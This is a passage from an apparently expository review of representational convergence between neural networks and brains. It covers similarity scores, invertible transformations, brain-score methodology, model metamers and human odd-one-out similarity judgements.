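The first layer copies its input, and the readout computes the sum and difference of the two hidden numbers. If two measurements describe a husky as (1, 1), a wolf as (2, 1) and a poodle as (1, 3), the outputs are (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, −2).

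Now take an invertible table *Q* = [3 1; 1 1]. Multiply the first layer by *Q* and the readout by its inverse:

*QW*₁ = [3 1; 1 1], *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ = [0 1; 1 −2]

The husky's hidden representation becomes (4, 2), the wolf's (7, 3) and the poodle's (6, 4). The new readout returns the second hidden number, and then the first minus twice the second. That gives (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, −2) again. The outputs will match for any input whatever, because *Q*⁻¹ undoes *Q*. The distances between the hidden representations are another matter:

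| Pair | Original network | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Husky and poodle | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Wolf and poodle | 2.24 | 1.41 |

All the distances have changed and their order has reversed, so RSA, which correlates the ranks of the distances, is −1. CKA, which compares overall geometry, is 0.37, while randomly pairing the same animals would give 0.66 on average. The two networks compute the same function even though they are less alike than chance by these scores.

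Networks with identical hidden representations can also compute different outputs. If we keep the original first layer and replace the readout with [−1 −1; −1 1], the hidden representations stay the same, so every similarity score is perfect, but every output changes sign.

The first result depends on the choice of score. A score that ignored all invertible linear changes, such as how well one representation predicts the other by linear regression, would rate the first pair as identical. It would also rate the second pair as identical, even though those two networks give opposite answers, because no score computed from the hidden layer alone can distinguish them.

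### How much freedom a task leaves

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for every pair of weight tables that solves a given task as well as possible in a two-layer linear network. The formula allows more than changes like *Q*. A network may also carry input information that the task doesn't need, provided the readout cancels it, and its weights for kinds of input that never occur in training can take any value.

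A task therefore leaves a network's hidden representations almost arbitrary. In one demonstration, the network had to learn where items belonged in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They call such representations *task-agnostic* because the similarities between items depend on which solution the network happens to have.

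Two kinds of solution have *task-specific* representations, in which the training data determine all the similarities. The notation ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of a table's entries, and *X* is the table of training inputs.

- *Minimum representation-norm* solutions make ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² as small as possible. They keep the hidden activity and the readout weights small.
- *Minimum weight-norm* solutions make ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² as small as possible. They keep both sets of weights small.

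In either case, the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected, which leaves the distances between representations unchanged. On the hierarchy task, the similarities followed the hierarchy in the first kind of solution but mixed it with the statistics of the inputs in the second. Two task-specific networks that compute the same function can therefore have different similarities if their solutions are of different kinds.

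Why would a network have either kind? Braun and colleagues' answer is noise in the weights. The hidden activity multiplies any error in the readout weights, so large activity makes such errors worse. The readout weights likewise multiply any error that comes from the first layer. For suitably scaled random noise in both layers, a network that solves the task has an expected error of

(‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² + *c*) / 2*P*

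where *P* is the number of training examples and *c* is the same for every solution. The minimum representation-norm solutions are exactly the ones that make this smallest.

In the animal example, the sum ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² is 17 + 4 = 21 for the original network and 130 + 6 = 136 after the change. The lowest sum possible with these outputs is about 15. Every network that reaches it has the same three distances, 0.90, 1.50 and 2.05, in the same order as the distances between the outputs.

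Good generalisation doesn't narrow the choice in this way. The original and changed networks give the same answer to every input, so neither a test set nor noise in the inputs can distinguish them. Braun and colleagues prove both points in general.

Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different hidden representations, though nobody has a complete formula for how these representations can vary. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. They also rebuilt trained networks in ways that preserve the function exactly, for example by adding hidden units that don't affect the output. Most of these rebuilt networks lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise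 in the weights increased, as one would expect from the linear theory.

The final layer of a language model also has the freedom *Q*. A known theorem shows that, under mild conditions, if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every next word, their final representations can differ only by this invertible linear change. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee such a match. In its experiments, an image classifier trained twice reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one run placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. On simpler synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may shrink with network size.

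### Why easy features dominate the scores

A similarity score can also mislead even when the two systems' readouts work in the same way, because a system can rely on features that take up very little of its representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of 32-digit binary strings. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit. The hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of 1s. The networks reported both perfectly on new strings, and the final layer used both in the same way, with one output for each.

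The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using linear regression to predict every unit's activity from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature around 5 per cent. CKA in effect squares these shares, so if each feature lay along a single direction, the easy one would count about a hundred times as much as the hard one.

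RSA has the same weakness: it grouped networks by their easy features, regardless of what else they computed. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. When networks learned several features at once, those trained on hard features looked less like others trained on the same hard features than like networks trained on easy features of the same digits.

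The bias toward easy features seems to have two causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between easy and hard features but did not close it. The other is that a hard feature can be computed in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can check that at least one is and that they aren't both, or it can check separately whether only the first is and whether only the second is. These methods produce different activity in the hidden layer, so the feature's variance is spread over more directions, and two networks that compute the same feature may have different representations. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four digits, the gap disappeared.

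The networks were small and the tasks artificial, and in the 2024 paper some combinations of architecture and training method shifted the bias or even reversed it. Still, the broad pattern appeared in several architectures, and it suggests that the convergence results may show less than they seem to. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that systems converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every system's representation whether or not they matter most to what the system does.

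### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate how far representation and computation can diverge with *homomorphic encryption*, a family of methods for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could send encrypted records to an outside company and get back an encrypted result that only the hospital could read.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Someone who has chosen a secret odd number, say 101, can encrypt a 0 or a 1 by adding a small even number and a multiple of 101. A 1 might become 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, or 1 + 8 + 303 = 312. To decrypt the result, they divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1). The numbers 712 and 312 leave remainders of 5 and 9, so both decrypt to 1.

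Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,024, whose remainder is 14. That is even, which correctly says that two 1s make an even total. Multiplying them gives 222,144, whose remainder is 45. That is odd, which matches 1 × 1 = 1. Sums and products are enough to build any calculation on binary digits. For example, adding four encrypted digits would compute the hard feature in the experiment above, as long as the total of the small even numbers isn't too large for the secret number.

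You can't tell what encrypted numbers stand for from the distances between them. The two encrypted versions of 1 are 400 apart, but one of them, 712, is right next to 713, which stands for 0. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would therefore show no resemblance between a program that worked on plain digits and one that worked on encrypted digits, even though both carried out the same calculation step by step.

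Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute with representations an observer cannot read, so intelligence does not require readable representations. Nobody suggests that trained networks encrypt their representations, and homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues take this slowness as a hint that efficiency may push both brains and networks towards simpler formats that are more alike.

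### Two networks that draw the same skull

Encryption separates representation from function by design, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap between the two in networks that nobody had designed to have one. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network draws each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull.

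Kumar and colleagues started with a network that had the same layout and random weights. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, to train it to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical. Each picture contains its network's output for every pixel, so the two networks agree on all their inputs, whereas most comparisons can check only a sample.

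The two networks are very different inside. Each hidden unit has an activity level at every pixel, so its activity can be viewed as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they are an irregular patchwork, with no left-right symmetry until the output.

In the bred network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call what the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the information behind one concept, such as the skull's symmetry, is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the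 ideal opposite a *unified factored representation*.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the patchwork was a tidy representation that only looked disordered because of the chosen axes, since a change like *Q* can make any representation look strange. They tried a different set of axes for the hidden activity, and also moved all the weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network's distortions were still meaningless, and the bred network's were still orderly.

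Whether large models have the same problem is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could total three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but when given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it reported ten animals instead of nine. We would expect this if the model had separate, unconnected ways of adding. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that these had merged into one method or only that there were now enough of them to cover both cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data, a different architecture or a well-chosen penalty during training might fix the problem. The skull network also learned from a single picture, while a language model sees so many cases of addition that a general method should be useful.

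### Does training choose the constrained solutions?

Defenders of the convergence argument can accept all of this and reply that real networks do not arrive at their solutions at random. If training reliably finds the constrained ones, the elephants are mathematically possible but have little bearing on trained networks.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give this reply its strongest mathematical support, explaining a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). They consider linear networks of any depth, with fixed layers before and after them. Almost all of the best solutions are unaligned, for the reason the animal example illustrates. But networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, the randomness adds a penalty to the error:

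average error + *η* × average ‖∇*ℓ*‖²

Here *η* is the step size, and ∇*ℓ* is the gradient, which measures how much the error on an example changes as each weight changes. A change like *Q* affects the second term but not the first. In the limit of small steps, the penalty selects one representation, up to rotation and scale. Two networks with different widths and depths then learn the same representation, even if one of them received transformed inputs.

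Ziyin and Chuang list strict conditions for the theorem. The match fails if the networks have different targets, or if each receives features that the other doesn't. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also break the match, because the solution with the smallest weights depends on the form of the inputs. The condition about targets matters most for comparisons with people, because people, unlike language models, aren't trained to predict the next word of internet text.

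Experiments on the Picbreeder images suggest that ordinary training needs help to produce compositional networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) scored networks by the share of weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. Three standard methods of removing surplus connections produced networks that scored zero. Removing units with near-duplicate activity worked better, but only near a particular network depth, which varied by picture.

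In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network during training, which learned to compress and rebuild the first network's hidden activity. Training penalised the first network for activity that the second could not rebuild. Regular patterns compress well, so the penalty favoured them. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more orderly hidden units than one trained without the penalty, and almost the same output. On division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, the best version of the method reached the general solution in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Fractured representations can therefore be avoided, with practical benefits, but standard training does not reliably avoid them.

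Even if training always found the constrained solutions, the reply would only partly repair the argument from convergence. The reply shows that systems with the same task tend to have the same representation, but the argument infers a shared computation from a shared representation. Braun and colleagues' formula partly supports that inference. In a network with the most noise-resistant kind of solution, the similarities between item representations determine the outputs up to a rotation or reflection. If two such networks have matching similarities, any two items that get similar outputs in one network also get similar outputs in the other. The outputs themselves can still differ, because reversing the sign of every output is also a rotation or reflection. For example, the noise-resistant version of the sum-and-difference network has exactly the same similarities as the noise-resistant version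 of a network that gives the same outputs with their signs reversed.

### Testing whether a system uses a representation

The other reply is that researchers can use tests other than similarity scores. One is *model stitching*, which connects the front of one network to the back of another through a small trained adapter and checks whether the combination still works. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that researchers have to run this test in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the adapter, but the reverse can fail because the output may have lost information that the input had.

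Almudévar and Ortega also prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. They call two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar if an ideal readout could get the same results from each. By these definitions, the sum-and-difference network and its opposite are functionally identical, and stitching the front of one to the back of the other would work perfectly. The theorem is consistent with the rest of this section because it describes what a system could do with its representation, and the system's actual readout may do something else.

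Researchers can test the readout through causal intervention, changing the internal activity and observing the effect on the output. Raising the first hidden number by 1 raises both outputs by 1 in the sum-and-difference network and lowers both by 1 in its opposite. This single intervention distinguishes the two networks, which no similarity score could do.

In a large model, it is hard to know where to intervene. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose their targets with the same variance-based tools that favour easy features, so they may confirm that an easy feature matters and never test the hard one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour, making one of several causes look like the only one. They recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and looking for the parts of the representation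 that produce each part of that behaviour. This would be easy for a network with two outputs, because a researcher would soon notice that the easy feature explains only one of them.

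## Comparisons with human brains and human perception

Researchers comparing two artificial networks can record every number inside both, but recordings of brains are noisy and much less complete. Electrodes in a monkey's cortex record from a few hundred sites, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in people, averages over many thousands of neurons in each small cube of tissue. Most comparisons with brains therefore use a *brain score*, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts the recordings for the same inputs.

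### How a brain score is computed

A common test uses recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to whole objects. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the procedure of Brain-Score, a public collection of such tests. Its IT data are responses to 2,560 images, recorded at 168 electrodes.

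1. Run the same images through the model and record the activity of one layer.
2. For each electrode, use 90 per cent of the images to find the weighted sum of the layer's activity that comes closest to the electrode's responses.
3. Use those weights to predict the responses to the other 10 per cent, and correlate the predictions with the real responses. Do this ten times with different splits.
4. Divide the result by the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that any model could reach with recordings this noisy.

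A layer may have more units than there are images. Some weighted sum will then fit the first 90 per cent perfectly, whatever the layer represents, which is why only the held-out images count. Many studies also penalise large weights, a method known as ridge regression. If *y* is an electrode's response to an image and *z* is the layer's activity, ridge regression finds the weights *w* that minimise

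Σ (*y* − *w*·*z*)² + *α*‖*w*‖²

where the sum runs over the training images and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the image determines half the variance in an electrode's responses, and the other half is noise that changes each time the monkey sees the same image. Even a perfect model could predict only the first half, so its correlation with the recordings would be √0.5, or about 0.71. This is the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.35 would get a score of about 0.5, which is its correlation divided by the ceiling.

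Researchers usually try every layer and keep the best one for each brain area, which can inflate scores, as it does when networks are compared with each other. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, avoided this by using only the training images to choose layers. They also found that the amount of brain data used to fit the weights affected the score more than anything they changed about the models. For four of their datasets, the fitted curve approached a perfect score as the amount of data increased. A brain score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a model has captured half of what the brain does. Comparing models on the same recordings is safer than interpreting a score on its own.

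### Do better vision models fit the brain better?

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, for several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. On the Brain-Score benchmark, this held until networks labelled about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, when the best of them explained about half of the variance in the responses. Beyond that, brain scores fell as accuracy rose.

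Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the test with several hundred networks from a public library and a second set of recordings from monkey brains. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. They found the same reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, fitted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

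Their explanation is that newer networks recognise objects by different means. Players of an online game called ClickMe had marked the parts of a picture that best identify the object. The researchers mapped which pixels most affected each network's decision and compared these maps with the players' maps. Agreement was highest for a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, whose maps explained about half of the variance in the human ones. Agreement dropped steeply in more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds and watermarks.

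Other large studies find a plateau instead of a fall. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and fitted curves to the results, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training:

- Brain score: 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)
- Similarity to primate behaviour: 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

The first curve levels off at 0.48. The second approaches a perfect score very slowly, because halving the remaining gap takes roughly a hundred thousand times as much computation.

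"Behaviour" here means which objects a network or a primate confuses with each other. A network's confusions can become more like a primate's while its match with the ClickMe maps gets worse. For example, a person and a network might both mistake a husky for a wolf, the person because of its face and the network because of the snow behind it.

The 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets, including human fMRI and recordings of electrical and magnetic fields outside the skull. Brain scores levelled off in every kind of recording, and networks trained on up to 2.2 billion images scored near the curve fitted to much smaller networks. Among networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, accuracy and brain score still correlated at about 0.7.

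The most favourable evidence for continued convergence comes from Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and varied one factor at a time. Larger versions predicted human fMRI recordings better:

| Adjustable weights in the model | Average correlation with fMRI |
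|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Larger models predicted brain activity consistently but only slightly better, and a model about fifty times larger gained roughly 11 per cent. Training mattered much more, raising the correlation for a version with seven billion weights from 0.03 to 0.09. Half of that gain came in the first 2 per cent of training. These are raw correlations, averaged over the whole brain and not divided by a noise ceiling. The model learned to predict the brain's early visual areas first and the prefrontal areas last.

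Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical models on ten million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. All three became more brain-like, so some of the similarity does not depend on seeing what people see. But the model trained on ordinary photographs resembled the brain most, even in the primary visual cortex, which fits Kulveit's view that learners share more when they share more of their environment.

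The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they measure progress differently. Linsley's group plots brain scores against accuracy, while Raugel's group varies size and training within one family of models. Linsley's trend lines also use only the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, whereas Gokce's curves use all the networks. The correlation of 0.7 doesn't rule out a modest fall at the top of its range, because that range starts 30 points below Linsley's turning point. The scaling curves are better evidence against a general decline.

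Current evidence suggests that brain scores have almost stopped rising as networks become more capable, and may be falling for the most accurate ones. If increasingly capable systems were converging on a representation that brains already have, we would expect the scores to keep rising.

### Language models and listeners

Language allows a sharper test because researchers can compare language models with a much simpler alternative, static word vectors. A *static word vector* is a list of numbers that stands for a word wherever it appears, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan". A transformer, the design behind most current language models, revises each word's vector at every layer based on the surrounding words. If language models predict brain activity because they process sentences as the brain does, these contextual vectors should predict it much better than static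 ones, and successive layers should match successive stages of processing in the cortex.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found little sign of either. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Their main model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer, and they took their static vectors from fastText. They tested every prediction on a whole section of the story that they had not used to fit the regression.

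BERT predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages, which is good evidence that the match doesn't depend on one language. However, fastText predicted brain activity at least as well in each language. BERT's layers became steadily less alike the further apart they were, as measured by CKA, yet they predicted brain activity about equally well. The layer that best predicted each region's activity did not change in a consistent order from sensory areas to higher ones. Two other transformers, GPT-2 and Mistral, showed no such order in English either.

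BERT and fastText differ in several ways, including their training data and vocabulary, so BERT's own input layer, where words have no context yet, is a cleaner baseline than fastText. In English, BERT's last layer predicted brain activity better than the input layer did. The last layer explained some variance that the input layer did not in 46 of 416 regions, while the input layer explained no unique variance in any region. Context therefore improves prediction, but the improvement is not specific to the regions thought to process context.

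The study's design limited how much context could affect the results. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and the story was simple. fMRI images taken every two seconds may also miss fast changes as a listener revises the meaning of a sentence. The result for the order of layers was different in vision. In Raugel's study, early layers tended to match early visual areas and later layers higher ones, although the correlation was only 0.38.

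A language model that predicts brain activity well may still rely on different information to predict the next word. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) studied five language models and estimated how much each word of a text contributed to predicting the reader's brain activity and to predicting the next word. The words that mattered most for each prediction were largely different. Next-word prediction relied on syntax and on words at the start and end of the passage, while brain prediction relied more on meaning and on the story's characters and events.

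### Making a model less brain-like

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether a model relies on the information it shares with the brain, which correlations can't show, by trying to remove that information. They gave BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model a second output, which learned to predict fMRI recordings of people reading stories. They reversed the training signal from this output before it reached the rest of the model, so the model learned to represent text in ways that made brain activity hard to predict. Ordinary training preserved its ability to predict words. They trained control models the same way, but with the brain recordings in shuffled order.

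The less brain-like models did worse overall on more than 200 language tests, and the difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance in one set of recordings (*p* = 0.055) and was inconsistent in the other. Averaged across models, the difference was not significant in any single area of language, such as syntax or meaning. Models trained to better predict brain activity beat the controls in every setting, but they didn't always beat the original models.

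This evidence comes from an intervention, so it is stronger than a correlation. But the tests train a classifier to read linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's representations, so they measure what information is present, not how the model uses it. Brain recordings of a reader reflect the meanings and grammatical roles of words, so a model can hardly stop predicting those recordings without losing some of that information. The tests would detect that loss whether or not the model and the brain process sentences in the same way. The result is therefore compatible with Yang's. Language models and brains share information about words that is useful to both, but they may compute with it differently.

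Training after the initial stage can also change how brain-like a model is. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used RSA to compare language models with fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. A version of Llama trained for creativity still matched the brain activity behind the more creative answers, while a version trained on step-by-step reasoning aligned negatively with the same activity. Both versions came from the same model family, so what they learned about the world in their original training can't explain the difference.

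### How well one human brain matches another

Human brains also differ from one another, but a recent study shows that their representations can match closely. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. For each person, they trained a separate program to turn the recordings into vectors that stayed similar when that person saw the same photograph again. They then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's vectors into another's, without using any photographs that both people had seen.

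The method first groups each person's vectors into clusters. It then matches one person's clusters with another's by comparing their relative positions, and refines the rotation step by step. The researchers tested the result on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. After the rotation, the nearest of the second person's 515 vectors belonged to the same photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Using shared photographs to find the rotation raised this only to 88 per cent.

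This kind of match is stricter than a brain score, because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, while the regression behind a brain score can stretch some directions and discard others. Even so, the correlation between two people's tables of distances averaged only 0.63, so people don't share an exact geometry either.

The study compares people with one another. They have the same kind of brain and grow up in similar surroundings, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI systems share their representations. In one indirect comparison with AI, the researchers used a vision model's vectors as the common space between two people, and the nearest photograph was the right one at most 48 per cent of the time. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the vision models, because the researchers' own program had learned specifically to recognise repeated photographs. The vision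 models' spaces did better on the correlation between distances, at 0.67 to 0.73. Finding a rotation between a model and a brain without any shared pictures would be much stronger evidence for convergence than the brain scores now available.

### Images that people and models see differently

All these brain comparisons use natural photographs or ordinary language. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so two systems could agree on every natural photograph and still disagree on almost all other images.

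An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, like the apple that a classifier labels a toaster. Small changes can have large effects because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that, for small changes, a classifier's preference for "toaster" over "apple" depends on a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. If you change every number by the same small amount, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 388 times the effect of a single change (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528). If you instead choose each direction to match the sign of the weight, all 150,528 effects add up, and the total is about 388 times that of an equally faint random pattern.

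Adversarial examples change a model's answer while people still see the same object. By contrast, *model metamers* are images that look completely different to people but produce the same internal activity in the model. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made model metamers by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image, such as one of an elephant. Information flows only forward in the networks they tested, so every later layer must also respond in nearly the same way. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still see an elephant in the adjusted noise.

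Metamers made from early layers remained recognisable to people. Those made from late layers mostly looked like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories did little better than chance, while the networks classified them as easily as the originals. The same was true of networks trained without labels and networks that recognise spoken words. Three of the first five vision networks in the study ranked first, second and fourth on a brain-prediction benchmark at the time, so a network could rank highly on that benchmark and still classify images that people see as noise as if they were ordinary objects.

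A later paper, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), used a different method to search for images that a late layer responds to in the same way. Other networks could recognise the images it found far more often than metamers. A network's late layers may thus ignore some changes that people also ignore, as well as some that people notice. The unrecognisable metamers still prove that late layers ignore some changes people notice, but they don't show how common such changes are.

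Feather and colleagues also found that people could recognise a network's metamers about as well as other networks could, which suggests that much of the mismatch is peculiar to each network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by making metamers for four networks at once. With convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, even late-layer metamers became recognisable. This is some evidence for convergence, since what the four networks shared was apparently closer to human vision than what any one of them had learned. However, the study tested recognisability with other networks and measures of image quality rather than with people, and the method failed with standard vision transformers.

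### Training models to see more like people

If networks differ from people only because of how they were trained, better training should bring them closer, and several methods do. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reviews Feather's experiments and reports that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with the correct labels) made metamers more recognisable than any other method tried, but did not eliminate the difference between networks and people.

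Linsley and colleagues used the ClickMe maps in a method called *Harmonization*, which trains a network to classify images and to base its decisions on the parts that people marked. Harmonized networks predicted IT responses significantly better and responded to adversarial attacks more like humans do. Linsley and colleagues conclude that deep networks can still be good models of biological vision, but that further improvement "will not come for free from internet data".

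Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier, which produced the earlier example of a cloud relabelled as a mountain, uses no human maps. An attack that makes it mistake an elephant for a dinosaur colours the elephant green and adds spikes. Because the classifier processes low-resolution copies of each image, attacks can rely less on the faint pixel patterns that ordinary adversarial examples use.

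When Gokce and colleagues trained a network directly on brain recordings, its brain scores usually rose on other datasets as well, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of one experiment. The gains were at most about 0.02, and accuracy at recognising objects fell slightly. Better brain scores and more human-like perception also don't always go together. Some of the changes that made Feather's metamers more recognisable did not improve predictions of brain activity.

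## From similar judgements to shared concepts

Even an AI system that saw photographs exactly as people do might not share their concepts. Two systems share a concept only if they group the same cases together, draw the same conclusions about them, and extend the group to new cases in the same way.

Two people could sort mushrooms into the same groups using different concepts. One separates the poisonous mushrooms from the edible ones, and the other separates the red ones from the brown. In a wood where every red mushroom is poisonous and every brown one is edible, they sort them identically. But only the first person concludes that eating a red one would be dangerous, and the two would put a poisonous brown mushroom in different groups.

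Most comparisons of human and machine concepts measure only which things a person or a model treats as similar. This mainly tests how they group things.

### How the odd-one-out task works

In the most common test, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair, and it avoids rating scales, which people use differently. The photographs come from THINGS, which covers 1,854 everyday objects. Those objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, and researchers have collected human answers for 4.7 million of them.

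The third object matters because it provides context. An early paper on the data, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), gives the example of a tomato and a glass of milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

With enough choices, a program can work out which properties people go by. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them near zero, and takes the similarity *s* of two objects to be the inner product of their lists. The probability that people pair *a* with *b* when the third object is *c* is then

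P(*a*, *b*) = exp *s*(*a*, *b*) / [ exp *s*(*a*, *b*) + exp *s*(*a*, *c*) + exp *s*(*b*, *c*) ]

and the program adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the choices. Suppose it has found two properties, and gives the tomato (2, 0), milk and wine (1, 2) each, and the table (0, 0). The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2. With the table as the third object, people should pair them 79 per cent of the time. With wine as the third object, the figure drops to 5 per cent, because milk and wine have a similarity of 5. Nobody tells the program about food or drink. Researchers look afterwards at the objects that score highest on each property, or *dimension*, and give it a name.

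A vision network can do the task without instructions. Researchers run the three photographs through it, find the two whose representations are most similar, and count the third as the network's answer.

People often disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Researchers collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 of the triplets and estimated that no method could correctly predict more than 67.2 per cent of individual answers, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

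Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of vision networks this way in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. A network's accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.10 with its agreement with people, and larger networks did no better than small ones. The training data and the training objective mattered much more. The researchers also fitted a linear transformation of each network's representations to some of the human answers and tested it on other photographs. After this step, networks trained on the largest and most varied collections matched 60 to 61.5 per cent of human answers, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Networks represented food and animals well but objects connected with sport or royalty poorly.

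### The same answer for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) examined what the answers were based on. They extracted 68 dimensions from the human choices and 70 from 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Two raters, who did not know whether a dimension came from the humans or the network, judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as "food-related". The network's dimensions were more often about appearance, such as "round" or "green", or about both meaning and appearance.

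The researchers then removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network gave the same answer but relied on different dimensions, as the two mushroom pickers did.

Even when one of the network's dimensions matched a human dimension well, the two could differ on particular images. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but some photographs of animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, although the tendency was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

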